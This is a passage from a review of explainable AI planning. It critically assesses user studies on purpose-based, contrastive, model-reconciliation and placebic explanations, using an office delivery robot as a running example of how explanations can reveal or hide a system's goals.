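Users can learn about the robot's weights only from the value explanation, which gives their order but not their size. A user who reads it still doesn't know whether the robot would accept a five-second delay for the sake of the screen.

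### Adding a reason to an action

Three studies compared explanations that give reasons with explanations that state only the action or leave out the substance of the reason. In all three, people tended to prefer the explanations with reasons or to feel that they understood more.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) showed 100 online participants three grid maps, each with the best route for a robot. For every map, participants rated seven explanation formats, one of which was no explanation. The simplest explanation stated a single action, such as "We move east at grid 10." Two others added a reason, either that the move led to the shortest route or that it led to the most flexible route, the one with the most choices left. Participants rated how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it to be correct,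 both on five-point scales.

Adding either reason raised ratings of understanding. Explaining only the critical squares, where the choice of direction mattered most, lowered the ratings compared with listing every move. Chen and colleagues also tried giving reasons only for the moves at critical squares. They write that this did not increase understanding as they had hypothesised, but in their summary of the same results they claim that it did.

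The test that found highly significant differences between the seven formats (F(6, 2093) = 50.39, p ≤ 0.00001) overstates the certainty. Its 2,093 degrees of freedom show that it treated all 2,100 ratings as independent, although 100 people gave 21 each. The study measured participants' sense of understanding and, separately, which format they preferred. 46% preferred the action with the shortest-route reason, compared with 38% for the action alone. Participants never had to say what the robot was trying to minimise, or to predict its route on a new map.

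Kasenberg and colleagues tested their shopping robot on 89 people, who each read five short transcripts of conversations with it. One group read the full justifications, which stated the rules and which of them mattered more. Another read vague replies that left out the rules, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules". A third group got the same information as the first, but in an almost literal translation from the logical notation, with phrases like "always not leave the store and holding thing". Participants then rated their agreement with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" on a five-point scale.

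People who read the full justifications agreed more strongly than those who read the vague replies (p = 0.001) or the literal translations (p < 0.001). The other two groups did not differ significantly, even though the literal translations contained the rules. Clear wording evidently matters a great deal to how well people feel they understand. Those who read the literal translations may have learned the rules and simply found them unpleasant to read, or some readers of the full justifications may have taken in very little.

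Asking what the robot would do if it could afford neither item could have distinguished these possibilities. Anyone who understood the ranking would answer that it would leave with nothing. Trust was also higher with the full justifications, and the difference was significant compared with the literal translations (p = 0.004) but not with the vague replies (p = 0.060).

People's backgrounds can affect how much they value a reason. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) recruited 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. Only the robots' commentary differed. One robot gave reasons for its actions, such as having to wait for a break between the boulders. Another announced its actions without giving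 reasons ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabelled numbers, its estimates of the future reward from each available action.

Participants ranked the three robots by how understandable their explanations were, and on four other qualities. The students found reasons more understandable than action statements (p < 0.001). Among people without AI training, the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). Their written comments suggest this was because many liked the action statements for being brief and for confirming that the robot was doing what it had announced. Both groups found the numbers least understandable, but the students ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions (p = 0.011). One student wrote that the robot displaying numbers "seemed to know what it was doing" but admitted having no idea what it would do next.

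These rankings measure what people preferred and how well they felt they understood. The instructions had told everyone that the robots were fetching food, so the study couldn't show whether reasons help people work out a goal they haven't been told.

### Subgoals in a restaurant game

Das and colleagues did test performance, dividing 105 people into seven groups of 15 to play the cooking game. One group had no assistant. The other six had an assistant that gave bare recommendations, causal-link explanations or subgoal explanations. Two groups used each type, one with a reliable assistant and one with an assistant that made a poor suggestion about 15% of the time. Participants played two practice games, then two with the assistant's help and a final one without it.

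To create a poor suggestion, the program replaced the best action with one for a different, later meal. People followed the good suggestions about equally often with all three types of advice. In one of the two games with help, people who saw subgoal explanations avoided significantly more of the poor suggestions than those who saw bare recommendations or causal links (p < 0.05 for both). The subgoal may well have revealed the mistake, since a player who reads that an action is for the soup can check the display and see that another meal is due first.

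This is a good argument for stating each step's purpose, because a user who knows the overall goal can check whether the purpose fits it. But the office robot's user doesn't know the goal and would have to infer it from the stated purposes, which the game didn't require.

In the final game, both groups that had seen subgoal explanations delivered their meals with less total delay than the group that had received bare recommendations from the unreliable assistant (p < 0.05 for both). Das and colleagues conclude that players "learned the task objectives better" from subgoals than from causal links or bare recommendations. However, they don't report a significant advantage over causal links in this game. Every group also knew that the objective was to deliver the meals on time, and the subgoal groups had learned how to achieve it. The result is therefore evidence that subgoals improved players'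 skill at the task, but the game didn't test whether players understood the assistant's goal.

In a separate study, 20 people watched 25 short clips of the chef and picked the advice they preferred for understanding the next action. They chose subgoal explanations significantly more often than causal links, and causal links significantly more often than bare recommendations (p < 0.01 for both).

### How people rate goals, beliefs and purposes

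Kopecka and colleagues asked 468 people in the UK to rate, from 1 to 7, how useful explanations were for understanding 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation gave a belief, a goal or both, or simply restated the action. Each person rated seven explanations of each kind, so the total for a kind could range from 7 to 49.

| Explanation | Median total (out of 49) |
|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 |
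| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| Restated action | 20 |

All the differences in ratings were significant except the one between beliefs and goals. The survey is large and shows clearly that people like to read a reason that covers both the robot's aim and the circumstances. It measures perceived usefulness, a form of felt understanding. Participants with a more positive attitude towards the robot rated all four kinds of explanation higher, including the restated action, so part of any rating probably reflects goodwill.

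In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 54 participants watched short animated traffic scenes and wrote explanations of a blue car's behaviour. The researchers asked them separately why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the resulting 986 explanations on five-point scales for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single quality score.

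Answers to the question about the car's goal scored slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene (β = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). But answers about what had influenced the car did just as well (β = 0.10). The comparison is less clear because 73% of participants' explanations contained at least two of these types.

The stronger evidence for explaining actions by their purpose comes from the raters' own judgments of how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. These judgments predicted the quality score better than any other feature the researchers measured. But the same person gave both ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on every scale.

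Even when people were asked only to describe what the car did, 38% of the descriptions included purposes, in phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". Calling it a self-driving car rather than just a car made no detectable difference to how much purpose the explanations contained or how good they seemed. All the purposes were the writers' own interpretations of an animation. The researchers didn't tell the raters where the car was heading or ask them to work it out, so this study too measured how good an explanation seemed, not what people learned from it.

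### When one step serves two goals

When a step has two purposes, the one a system gives for it may not reveal the system's whole goal. Lindner and Olz describe a robot whose goal consists of three facts, that it has served a drink, served coffee and served water. Serving the coffee achieves the first two, and serving the water achieves the first and the third. Both actions therefore have a causal link to "served a drink", and the links don't show which action the robot performed for that purpose. The sentence "The robot serves coffee to have served a drink" is true, but a user who took it as the whole goal would expect serving tea to achieve the goal just as well.

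The explanations for chopping the tomato in the cooking game differ in the same way. The causal-link version reads "Chop the tomato for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal", while the subgoal version mentions only the salad. Das and colleagues count the longer sentence as ambiguous, and it is ambiguous for a cook who needs to know what to do with this tomato. But if a step contributes to two meals, mentioning only one hides the other.

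In the route-planning study's worked example, a robot at grid 10 can go east, which leaves about 5.7 squares to travel on average, or south, which leaves about 9.7. Going east also leaves four later choices, compared with two for south. So "because it leads to the shortest route" and "because it leads to the most flexible future route" are both true of going east. But the robot's reward in this example counts only distance, and the program calculated flexibility separately for the explanation. Someone who concluded that the robot values flexibility would make wrong predictions wherever the shortest route leaves few choices. Even so, 48% of participants in Chen and colleagues' study preferred the action with the flexibility reason, while 32% preferred the action alone.

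The calculation from the two corridors shows how a true reason can make a user's estimate worse. If both corridors take 10 steps, seeing the robot go left raises the probability that it is seeking the screen from 0.20 to 0.32. Now the display adds "to reach Room 12". A robot that only wants speed will always give that reason. The effect on the user's estimate depends on what a screen-seeking robot would have displayed:

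- If it would always mention the room and never the screen, the reason adds no information and the probability stays at 0.32.
- If it would pick one of its two purposes at random, the probability falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.4), or about 0.19. If the robot is in fact seeking the screen, the user is now further from the truth than before reading the plan.
- If it would always list every purpose of a step, the absence of the screen rules it out.

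The same sentence can be worthless, misleading or decisive, and the user can't tell which without knowing how the program selects reasons. A designer could solve much of the problem by listing every goal a step serves and telling users that the list is complete. The list would have to include preferences that the designer entered as costs. A program working only from causal links would miss these.

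None of the six studies tested this, because the researchers either told participants the goal or didn't check whether they had worked it out. An experimenter could test it by giving participants only the reason about Room 12, then asking them to predict the robot's route with the screen in the other corridor.

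## Justifying a plan by comparing it with alternatives

The sentence "I take the left corridor to reach Room 12" gives a purpose for the step, but the right corridor also leads to Room 12. A user who wonders about the screen wants to know why the robot went left instead of right. Researchers call the answer to this kind of question a *contrastive explanation*, and they call the option the system rejected the *foil*.

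People often ask why a plan is one way rather than another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. They classed about 90% of the questions as this kind. The most common type of question was why a particular action was in the plan.

A program can justify its plan by planning again with the user's alternative, listing conflicting aims, or correcting the user's understanding of the task. All three can help people understand the task, but they reveal the program's goal only under certain conditions.

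### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup and colleagues' program turns the user's question into a new planning problem. For the office robot, it would work like this:

1. The user selects the question "Why is *take left corridor* in the plan, rather than not being in it?"
2. The program adds a constraint that rules out the left corridor. It does this by inventing a fact that is true at the start, making the left corridor delete it, and requiring it to be true at the end.
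3. The planner solves the constrained problem and returns *load the parcel, take the right corridor, hand over the parcel*.
4. A validator checks that this plan also works in the original problem.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences highlighted, and can ask another question about either.

In the researchers' example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put pallets on shelves. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before Jerry brings the pallet for it. The user asks why Tom doesn't do this at least eight minutes later. In a new plan with this change, Tom is still in the way when Jerry needs to reach the shelf, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. By comparing the two plans, the user learns something about the warehouse that the original didn't show.

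The number displayed next to each plan affects what the user learns about the office robot's goal. Suppose the corridors are equally long and the robot counts missing the screen as three extra steps. If the display shows travel time, both plans take 10 steps, and "left is as short as right" is true whether or not the robot's goal involves the screen. If the display shows the total that the planner minimises, the left plan has a total of 10 and the right plan 13. A user who can see that the corridors are the same length will then realise that the robot is counting something besides distance.

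The comparison can also reveal that a strange choice was a mistake. Planners often return the best plan they can find in the time available, which may not be the best possible. When Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to difficult problems, the planner often found a better plan than the original. In one problem about moving crates, a constraint cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171 units. If the office robot's user asks about the right corridor and the new plan scores better by the robot's own standard, the robot went left because its planner missed the better plan. Without the comparison, the user might have inferred that the robot was interested in the screen.

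### Asking what the robot would do if things were different

A user can also ask how the robot would act in other layouts, instead of waiting to see. The table gives truthful answers from a robot that always takes the route that best meets its goals. As before, passing the screen or avoiding a crowd in the right corridor is worth three steps, and the corridors are equally long unless the question says otherwise.

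| Question | Speed only | Speed and the screen | Speed and avoiding the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is left as short as right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would you still go left if it took two steps more? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would you still go left if it took four steps more? | No | No | No |
| Would you still go left if the screen hung in the right corridor? | Either would do | No | Yes |

The question about two extra steps separates a robot whose only goal is speed from the other two. If speed is the only other possible goal, a "yes" would raise the probability of the screen goal from 0.32 to about 0.74, even for the less predictable robot in the earlier calculation. The last two questions put an upper limit on the screen's value and rule out the crowd as an explanation.

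These are hypothetical questions about things the robot hasn't done. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes them from contrastive questions about an action the robot took. Krarup and colleagues' constraints can't express a longer corridor, because they only rule out plans for the existing problem. But a designer could change the corridor's length in the problem file and rerun the planner. The answer would be truthful if the planner used the same goal and costs as when the robot is working. If the designer calculated the answer from travel time alone, a screen-seeking robot would falsely report that it would go right.

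### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues had 20 people use their program to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the highlighted differences and costs. The other ten saw the original and alternative plans side by side without these aids. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the explanations, including how well they felt they understood. The median rating was 4 out of 5 with the aids and 3 without.

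The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for a comparison of 20 people with that test statistic, so the researchers probably treated each person's ratings as independent. Both groups could see the alternative plan, so the study is evidence that highlighting the differences between plans helps. It doesn't show whether seeing an alternative plan is better than not seeing one, and no participant had to work out what the planner was minimising.

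Several participants wanted more than two plans to compare. One asked for "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". A user can see that the alternative takes longer without knowing why.

### Finding what makes the alternative worse

Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), describe a way to find the cause. Suppose a user asks why a delivery company sent Truck 1 instead of Truck 2. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" describes the difference between the plans. To find out why the route is longer, a program removes one detail of the problem at a time and plans again. If both trucks do equally well once the weight limit on a bridge is gone, the weight limit caused the difference. The researchers call such a simplified problem an *abstraction*, and score how much of the difference it removes:

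convergence = 1 − (difference in cost after removing the detail) / (original difference in cost)

If the program could access the office robot's real costs, the same test would identify the screen as the cause of the robot's choice. When the corridors are equally long, the original difference is 3. Removing the penalty for missing the screen would reduce it to 0, so the penalty's convergence is 1 − 0/3 = 1. Removing the parcel's weight would leave the difference at 3, so the weight's convergence is 0.

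Krarup and colleagues tested whether people explain differences this way. They gave 20 people four planning tasks, each with its best plan, and asked them to explain why adding a particular constraint made the plan worse or the task impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. The researchers matched 94% of the explanations to at least one abstraction. They found 265 abstractions, of which 60% removed the whole difference and 18% removed none of it.

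Participants sometimes gave irrelevant reasons for a plan's quality, even with a full description of the task. In a task about a satellite, they gave a plausible but wrong explanation for a delay, blaming the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do both while it was busy with something else, so neither caused the delay. All the participants knew the goal, so their explanations were about what made it harder to achieve.

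### Showing which aims conflict

Users sometimes ask why a plan doesn't achieve a particular outcome, for example "Why won't the parcel arrive within 11 steps?" In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested answers of the form "Because then we would have to forego *q*", where *q* is something the user would lose.

The method starts with a list of desirable properties for a plan. The program searches for combinations that no plan can satisfy together, and keeps only the minimal ones, in which dropping any single property makes the rest achievable. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so those two form a minimal conflict, which doesn't include shopping.

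When the user asks why a plan lacks property *p*, the program looks for minimal conflicts between *p* and properties the plan already satisfies. For example, if the plan includes the match, the answer to "Why can't I cook dinner?" is that the parent would have to give up the match. If there is no such conflict, the user learns that the plan could include *p* as well.

Suppose the office robot can take the left corridor, which passes the screen and takes 12 steps, or the right one, which takes 10. The list contains "parcel arrives within 11 steps" and "robot passes the screen", which conflict. If the robot goes left and a user asks why the parcel won't arrive within 11 steps, the program answers, "Because then we would have to forego passing the screen." It would give the same answer if the robot had gone left to avoid a crowd, because it checks which properties the plan satisfies, whether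 or not they are intended. The user could therefore mistake a side effect for the robot's motive. The program also can't mention the screen unless someone has put it on the list.

### Two trials of conflict explanations

Eifler and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people find good compromises. Participants planned truck deliveries, a parent's afternoon, or a Mars rover's work, with 100 people in each domain. Each property of a plan was worth a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find a plan worth as many points as possible, for a bonus of up to £2.50. Only half of the participants could ask why the plan lacked a property.

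In all three domains, the group with explanations had a higher average score throughout, but the difference was not always significant. The table gives the p-values.

| Domain | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck deliveries | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

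The researchers suspected that the rover task was too complex for people new to the tool. The gap was wider among participants who had used the tool in an earlier domain, but it still wasn't significant (p = 0.40 after 30 minutes). Participants gave the explanations an average helpfulness rating of 6 out of 7 in every domain, including this one, so their ratings didn't reflect how much the explanations had improved their scores.

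Some of the explanation group's advantage could come from how Eifler and colleagues filtered participants. They removed people from that group who never asked a question, but they couldn't do the same for the other group, which had no way to ask questions. The other group may therefore have kept more people who weren't making an effort. Still, the differences in two of the three domains are decent evidence that conflict explanations help people understand a planning task.

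Fouilhé and colleagues later compared two ways of presenting such explanations. In one group, 65 people chose questions from a fixed set and received answers from templates. In the other, 66 people could type their own questions or pick from suggestions. For this second group, language models translated the questions into formal queries and the results back into prose, while conventional algorithms found the plans and conflicts. Everyone had 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts.

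The groups scored about the same, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 with language models and 20.5 with templates, and the difference was not significant. Ten people in the language-model group found the best combination, compared with nine in the template group. People using language models asked half as many questions on average (11.4, compared with 22.8), though one question could trigger several queries. They also rated the explanations significantly more helpful.

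In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007). The template group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from conversational explanations when they engage with them, but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder. The researchers also write that their study "provides evidence of better performance" with language models, which the scores don't support. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either version helped.

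Participants in both trials learned which aims were compatible. They had no system preferences to discover, because the researchers told them how many points each aim was worth and the planner didn't use those values. This design is sensible for a tool that helps people decide what they want, but it doesn't show whether someone could use the same explanations to work out a system's goals.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

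A plan can also look wrong because the user has missed or misunderstood something. *Model reconciliation* treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's picture of the task. In Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the corrections are complete if they satisfy this condition:

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected user model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected user model

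The user model is the system's estimate of how the user sees the planning problem, including its facts, actions, costs and goal. The system compares this model with the robot's and searches for a set of corrections to the user model that would make the robot's plan optimal in it. A minimal explanation is the smallest such set.

The user didn't know about the cleaner, so they suspected that the robot was interested in the screen. Telling them "the right corridor is blocked" is enough for them to see that the longer left corridor is the best route. The robot might also know that a lift is out of order, but a minimal explanation would leave this out.

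The method can reveal the robot's goal, because the goal is part of the model. If both corridors are clear and the user already knows their lengths, no correction to the map will make the longer left corridor optimal. The program has to correct the user's beliefs about the robot's objective, for instance by stating that missing the screen counts as three extra steps.

In other cases, the same condition leaves the goal hidden. If the corridors are equally long, the left one is already optimal for a robot whose only goal is speed, so there is nothing to correct. If a cleaner has blocked the right corridor and the robot is also seeking the screen, the minimal explanation mentions only the blockage. The user will find out about the screen only when the plan can't be justified without mentioning it. A complete list of model differences would include the screen, but might be too long to read.

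A minimal explanation can also stop working when a later one adds information. Suppose the robot knows about a shortcut through the kitchen but knows the far door is locked. The user believes the shortcut is closed, so the robot's explanation for going left doesn't mention the shortcut. If a later explanation reveals that the shortcut is open but doesn't mention the door, the earlier trip will look like a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a type of explanation that avoids this by including whatever is needed to stay valid after later corrections.

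### Testing model reconciliation

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies about a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. The robot had an up-to-date map, while its human commander's map might be missing rubble or newly opened paths.

In the first study, participants took the robot's role and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that a route was correct and optimal. Twelve people could use as many corrections as they liked, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations. Many in the first group weren't sure that map corrections were enough, so they wrote comments as well. Some participants compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

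In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for an incorrect one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for an explanation were usually right. Some explanations proved only that the route was workable, and participants generally recognised this, so they weren't just answering "optimal" whenever they saw an explanation. But the study had no comparison group that judged the same routes without access to explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

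The studies tested whether people understood the quality of a plan, not the robot's goal. The game displayed the robot's destination from the start, and only the maps differed. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that their algorithm treats all model differences alike, so it could also correct a false belief about the robot's goal. The studies didn't test whether people would understand and believe such a correction.

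The robot can avoid the need for explanations by choosing the route that the commander expects. In the second study, these routes had an average plan cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's optimal routes. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though the expected route was optimal on their map.

### Choosing which correction to give

Several minimal explanations may satisfy the condition equally well, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people don't value them equally. The corrections in such explanations can concern the state of the world, the system's goals or the effects of its actions. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred explanations related to the effects of actions.

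Designers who follow this preference could make a goal harder to discover. If either "the right corridor no longer leads to Room 12" or "I also want to pass the screen" would make the robot's route look optimal, they would choose the first. Users may like that explanation better, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about the screen.

A more basic difficulty is that the program needs to know what the user believes. If the office robot's program wrongly assumes that the user knows about the screen, its explanation will leave the screen out. Most work on model reconciliation assumes that the program has the user's model in a form it can read. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) presents an alternative for cases where it doesn't, using a learned model to predict which information would help.

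### When the contrast leaves out the goal

Contrastive explanations are shorter than full ones because they leave out whatever the two options have in common. Winikoff illustrates this with a belief-desire-intention agent that fetches coffee from a kitchen. The agent needs a staff card to get in, and it takes its own instead of a colleague's. A full explanation of this step contains six items, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, the agent's preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, and the fact that the colleague with the office coffee machine is out. If the user asks why it took its own card *instead of the colleague's*, the explanation contains only two items: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

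The explanation now omits the goal of getting coffee, because either card would have served it. This saves time for a user who already knows the goal, but a user who doesn't know why the agent wanted a card loses the most useful part of the explanation.

For the office robot, the effect depends on how the designer represented the screen. The answer to "Why left instead of right?" leaves out the goal "Parcel in Room 12", since the robot can achieve it by either corridor. If "pass the screen" is an explicit goal that only the left corridor achieves, the answer includes it, and the delivery doesn't distract the user from it. But if the designer entered the screen only as a preference for one corridor over the other, the answer may be just "I prefer the left corridor."

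Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation in a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and analysed responses from 104 people. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones. Median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). They rated their understanding significantly higher in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), and with six comparisons that difference could easily be chance.

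When participants chose between the two formats, they preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation disappoints people if it answers a question they wouldn't have asked. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what participants wanted to know.

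Neither format produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff speculates that the explanations were too long or complicated. Some readers may instead have understood the reasons and disagreed with them, but the survey had no test of understanding that could distinguish these possibilities.

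## Fixed explanations that say the same thing every time

A program that gives contrastive explanations has to plan again or search for conflicts whenever a user asks a question. A designer can avoid that work by attaching the same sentence to every plan, such as the office robot's "This is the route that the planning system selected."

Many stock explanations are both fixed and placebic (containing no information), but an explanation can be one without the other. Only the lack of information stops a user from learning the AI's goal.

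### Why an empty sentence can't reveal the goal

When the corridors were equally long and the robot went left, the user put the probability that it was seeking the screen at 0.32. To take the stock sentence into account as well, the user adds one term to the calculation:

P(goal | plan, sentence) ∝ P(sentence | plan, goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(goal)

The new term is how likely the sentence is to appear, given the robot's plan and its goal. The sentence appears on every trip, so this probability is 1 for a speed-only robot and 1 for a screen-seeking robot:

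P(screen | left, sentence) = (0.2 × 0.95 × 1) / (0.2 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.32

The sentence hasn't changed the probability of the goal. It wouldn't if the display showed it on a random half of trips either, because its probability under each goal would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the 0.5s would cancel. Whenever a sentence is equally likely under every goal, P(goal | plan, sentence) = P(goal | plan). This holds however often the sentence is repeated, so anything the user may have learned about the goal after a hundred deliveries came from the routes.

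This is a limit on what a careful reader can learn. Actual readers may still feel that the sentence has answered their question.

### Harder cases

An explanation that never changes can still reveal the goal. Suppose every plan ends with "This robot delivers parcels and tries to pass the advertising screen." The designer of a speed-only robot would have no reason to write this. If the user allows a one-in-ten chance that a speed-only robot carries the sentence by mistake, reading it raises the probability of the screen goal from 0.32 to 0.83. Reading it again the next day adds no evidence, because the robot will display the same sentence whether or not it is true.

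An explanation made from a template can change with the plan and still give the user no new information. In "The robot is taking the *left* corridor because the planner chose the *left* corridor", the program has only copied a word that the user has already read. If the program instead filled the gaps with the planner's totals for the two routes, 10 and 13, the user could see that something besides distance counts.

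A designer might also state a general rule when the user first installs the app: "The robot takes the route with the fewest steps, counting a missed screen as three extra steps." This text never changes, but someone who remembers it and knows the building can predict the robot's route in any layout. Direct statements of the objective like this one worked well in Sanneman and Shah's experiments.

Standing disclaimers are harder to classify. If the manufacturer puts "The robot may not always choose the best route" on every robot, the disclaimer gives users no information about the goal. If only unreliable models carry it, it affects how much users should infer from the route. A user who concludes from it that the robot moves almost at random should infer much less about the goal from a detour past the screen, even though the disclaimer doesn't mention goals.

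### The copying-machine experiment

The idea that an empty reason can work as well as a real one comes from a field experiment. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

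The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). Anyone who asks to use a copying machine needs to make copies, so Langer and colleagues call the empty reason "redundant in an information theory sense". The table shows how many people agreed to the request.

| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
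| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, it worked no better than giving no reason, and the advantage of the real reason fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues conclude that people comply out of habit when a small request comes with anything that sounds like a reason, and start to think about the reason once the request takes some effort.

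The evidence for this is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The empty reason raised compliance in these groups by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14, so the true effect could be far smaller. Across both sizes of favour, compliance was 37.5% without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one, so the empty reason added 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The theory depends on the difference between small and large favours, which is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

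In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) again tested requests to use a copying machine, but with different wording. In a study of 82 people, fewer complied with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", which suggests they listened to the reason. Two further studies, of 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the 1978 results. As Gelman notes, Folkes changed the conditions and wording, so these weren't exact replications. Langer and colleagues replied that they had always held that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

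The copier studies don't establish that people accept empty reasons for trivial requests, though this remains plausible. They also measured only whether people let a stranger go first. The equivalent for the office robot would be whether the user lets it take the left corridor, which the user might do without knowing why it is going that way.

### Empty explanations in a nutrition app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether software could produce the same effect. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up nutrition app to choose meals for their mother, who in this scenario wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

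Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten read placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The remaining ten read that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain the app was of its recommendations. The table shows how many people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad.

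| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who had learned almost nothing about the algorithm were at least as likely to feel they understood it as people who had read how it worked. Eiband and colleagues didn't check what participants actually knew. They report no significance tests because the groups were so small, and all the participants had a background in IT.

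The placebic text also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the promise is still an argument for choosing the salad. Three people in the placebic group who turned down the salad said they knew the algorithm had promised a better result. The promise could therefore account for some of the group's salad choices.

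Eiband and colleagues point out that if a study compares a real explanation only with no explanation, any benefit might come from the mere presence of explanatory text. A placebic group lets researchers separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read.

### Empty explanations in chess lessons

Shymanski, Brue and Sen, who also ran the pension trial, used such a group in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). They taught online participants two chess tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one). Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles. When they made a wrong move, a program recommended the right one.

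One group saw only the recommended move. A second group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group read an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted five test puzzles without help. Participants earned higher scores for using fewer moves and less time.

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
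|---|---|---|
| Move only | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Move and placebic explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Move and actionable explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group that saw only moves (p = 0.024). Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty sentences gave people confidence. Once the help stopped, the placebic group had the lowest average, significantly below the actionable group's (p = 0.024). The actionable group's lead over the group that saw only moves was not significant.

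The researchers removed 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This may have excluded many of the people who learned least, so the averages cover only the more successful attempts.

The three groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction or of how much the program's explanations explained. Shymanski and colleagues take this to support their view that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation. With about 30 people per group, however, this result is weak evidence that the groups were equal. The placebic group was also no more satisfied than the group without explanations, which contradicts the researchers' prediction. The study does show that a questionnaire can fail to detect a difference in what people have learned.

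### When a meaningless explanation lowers confidence

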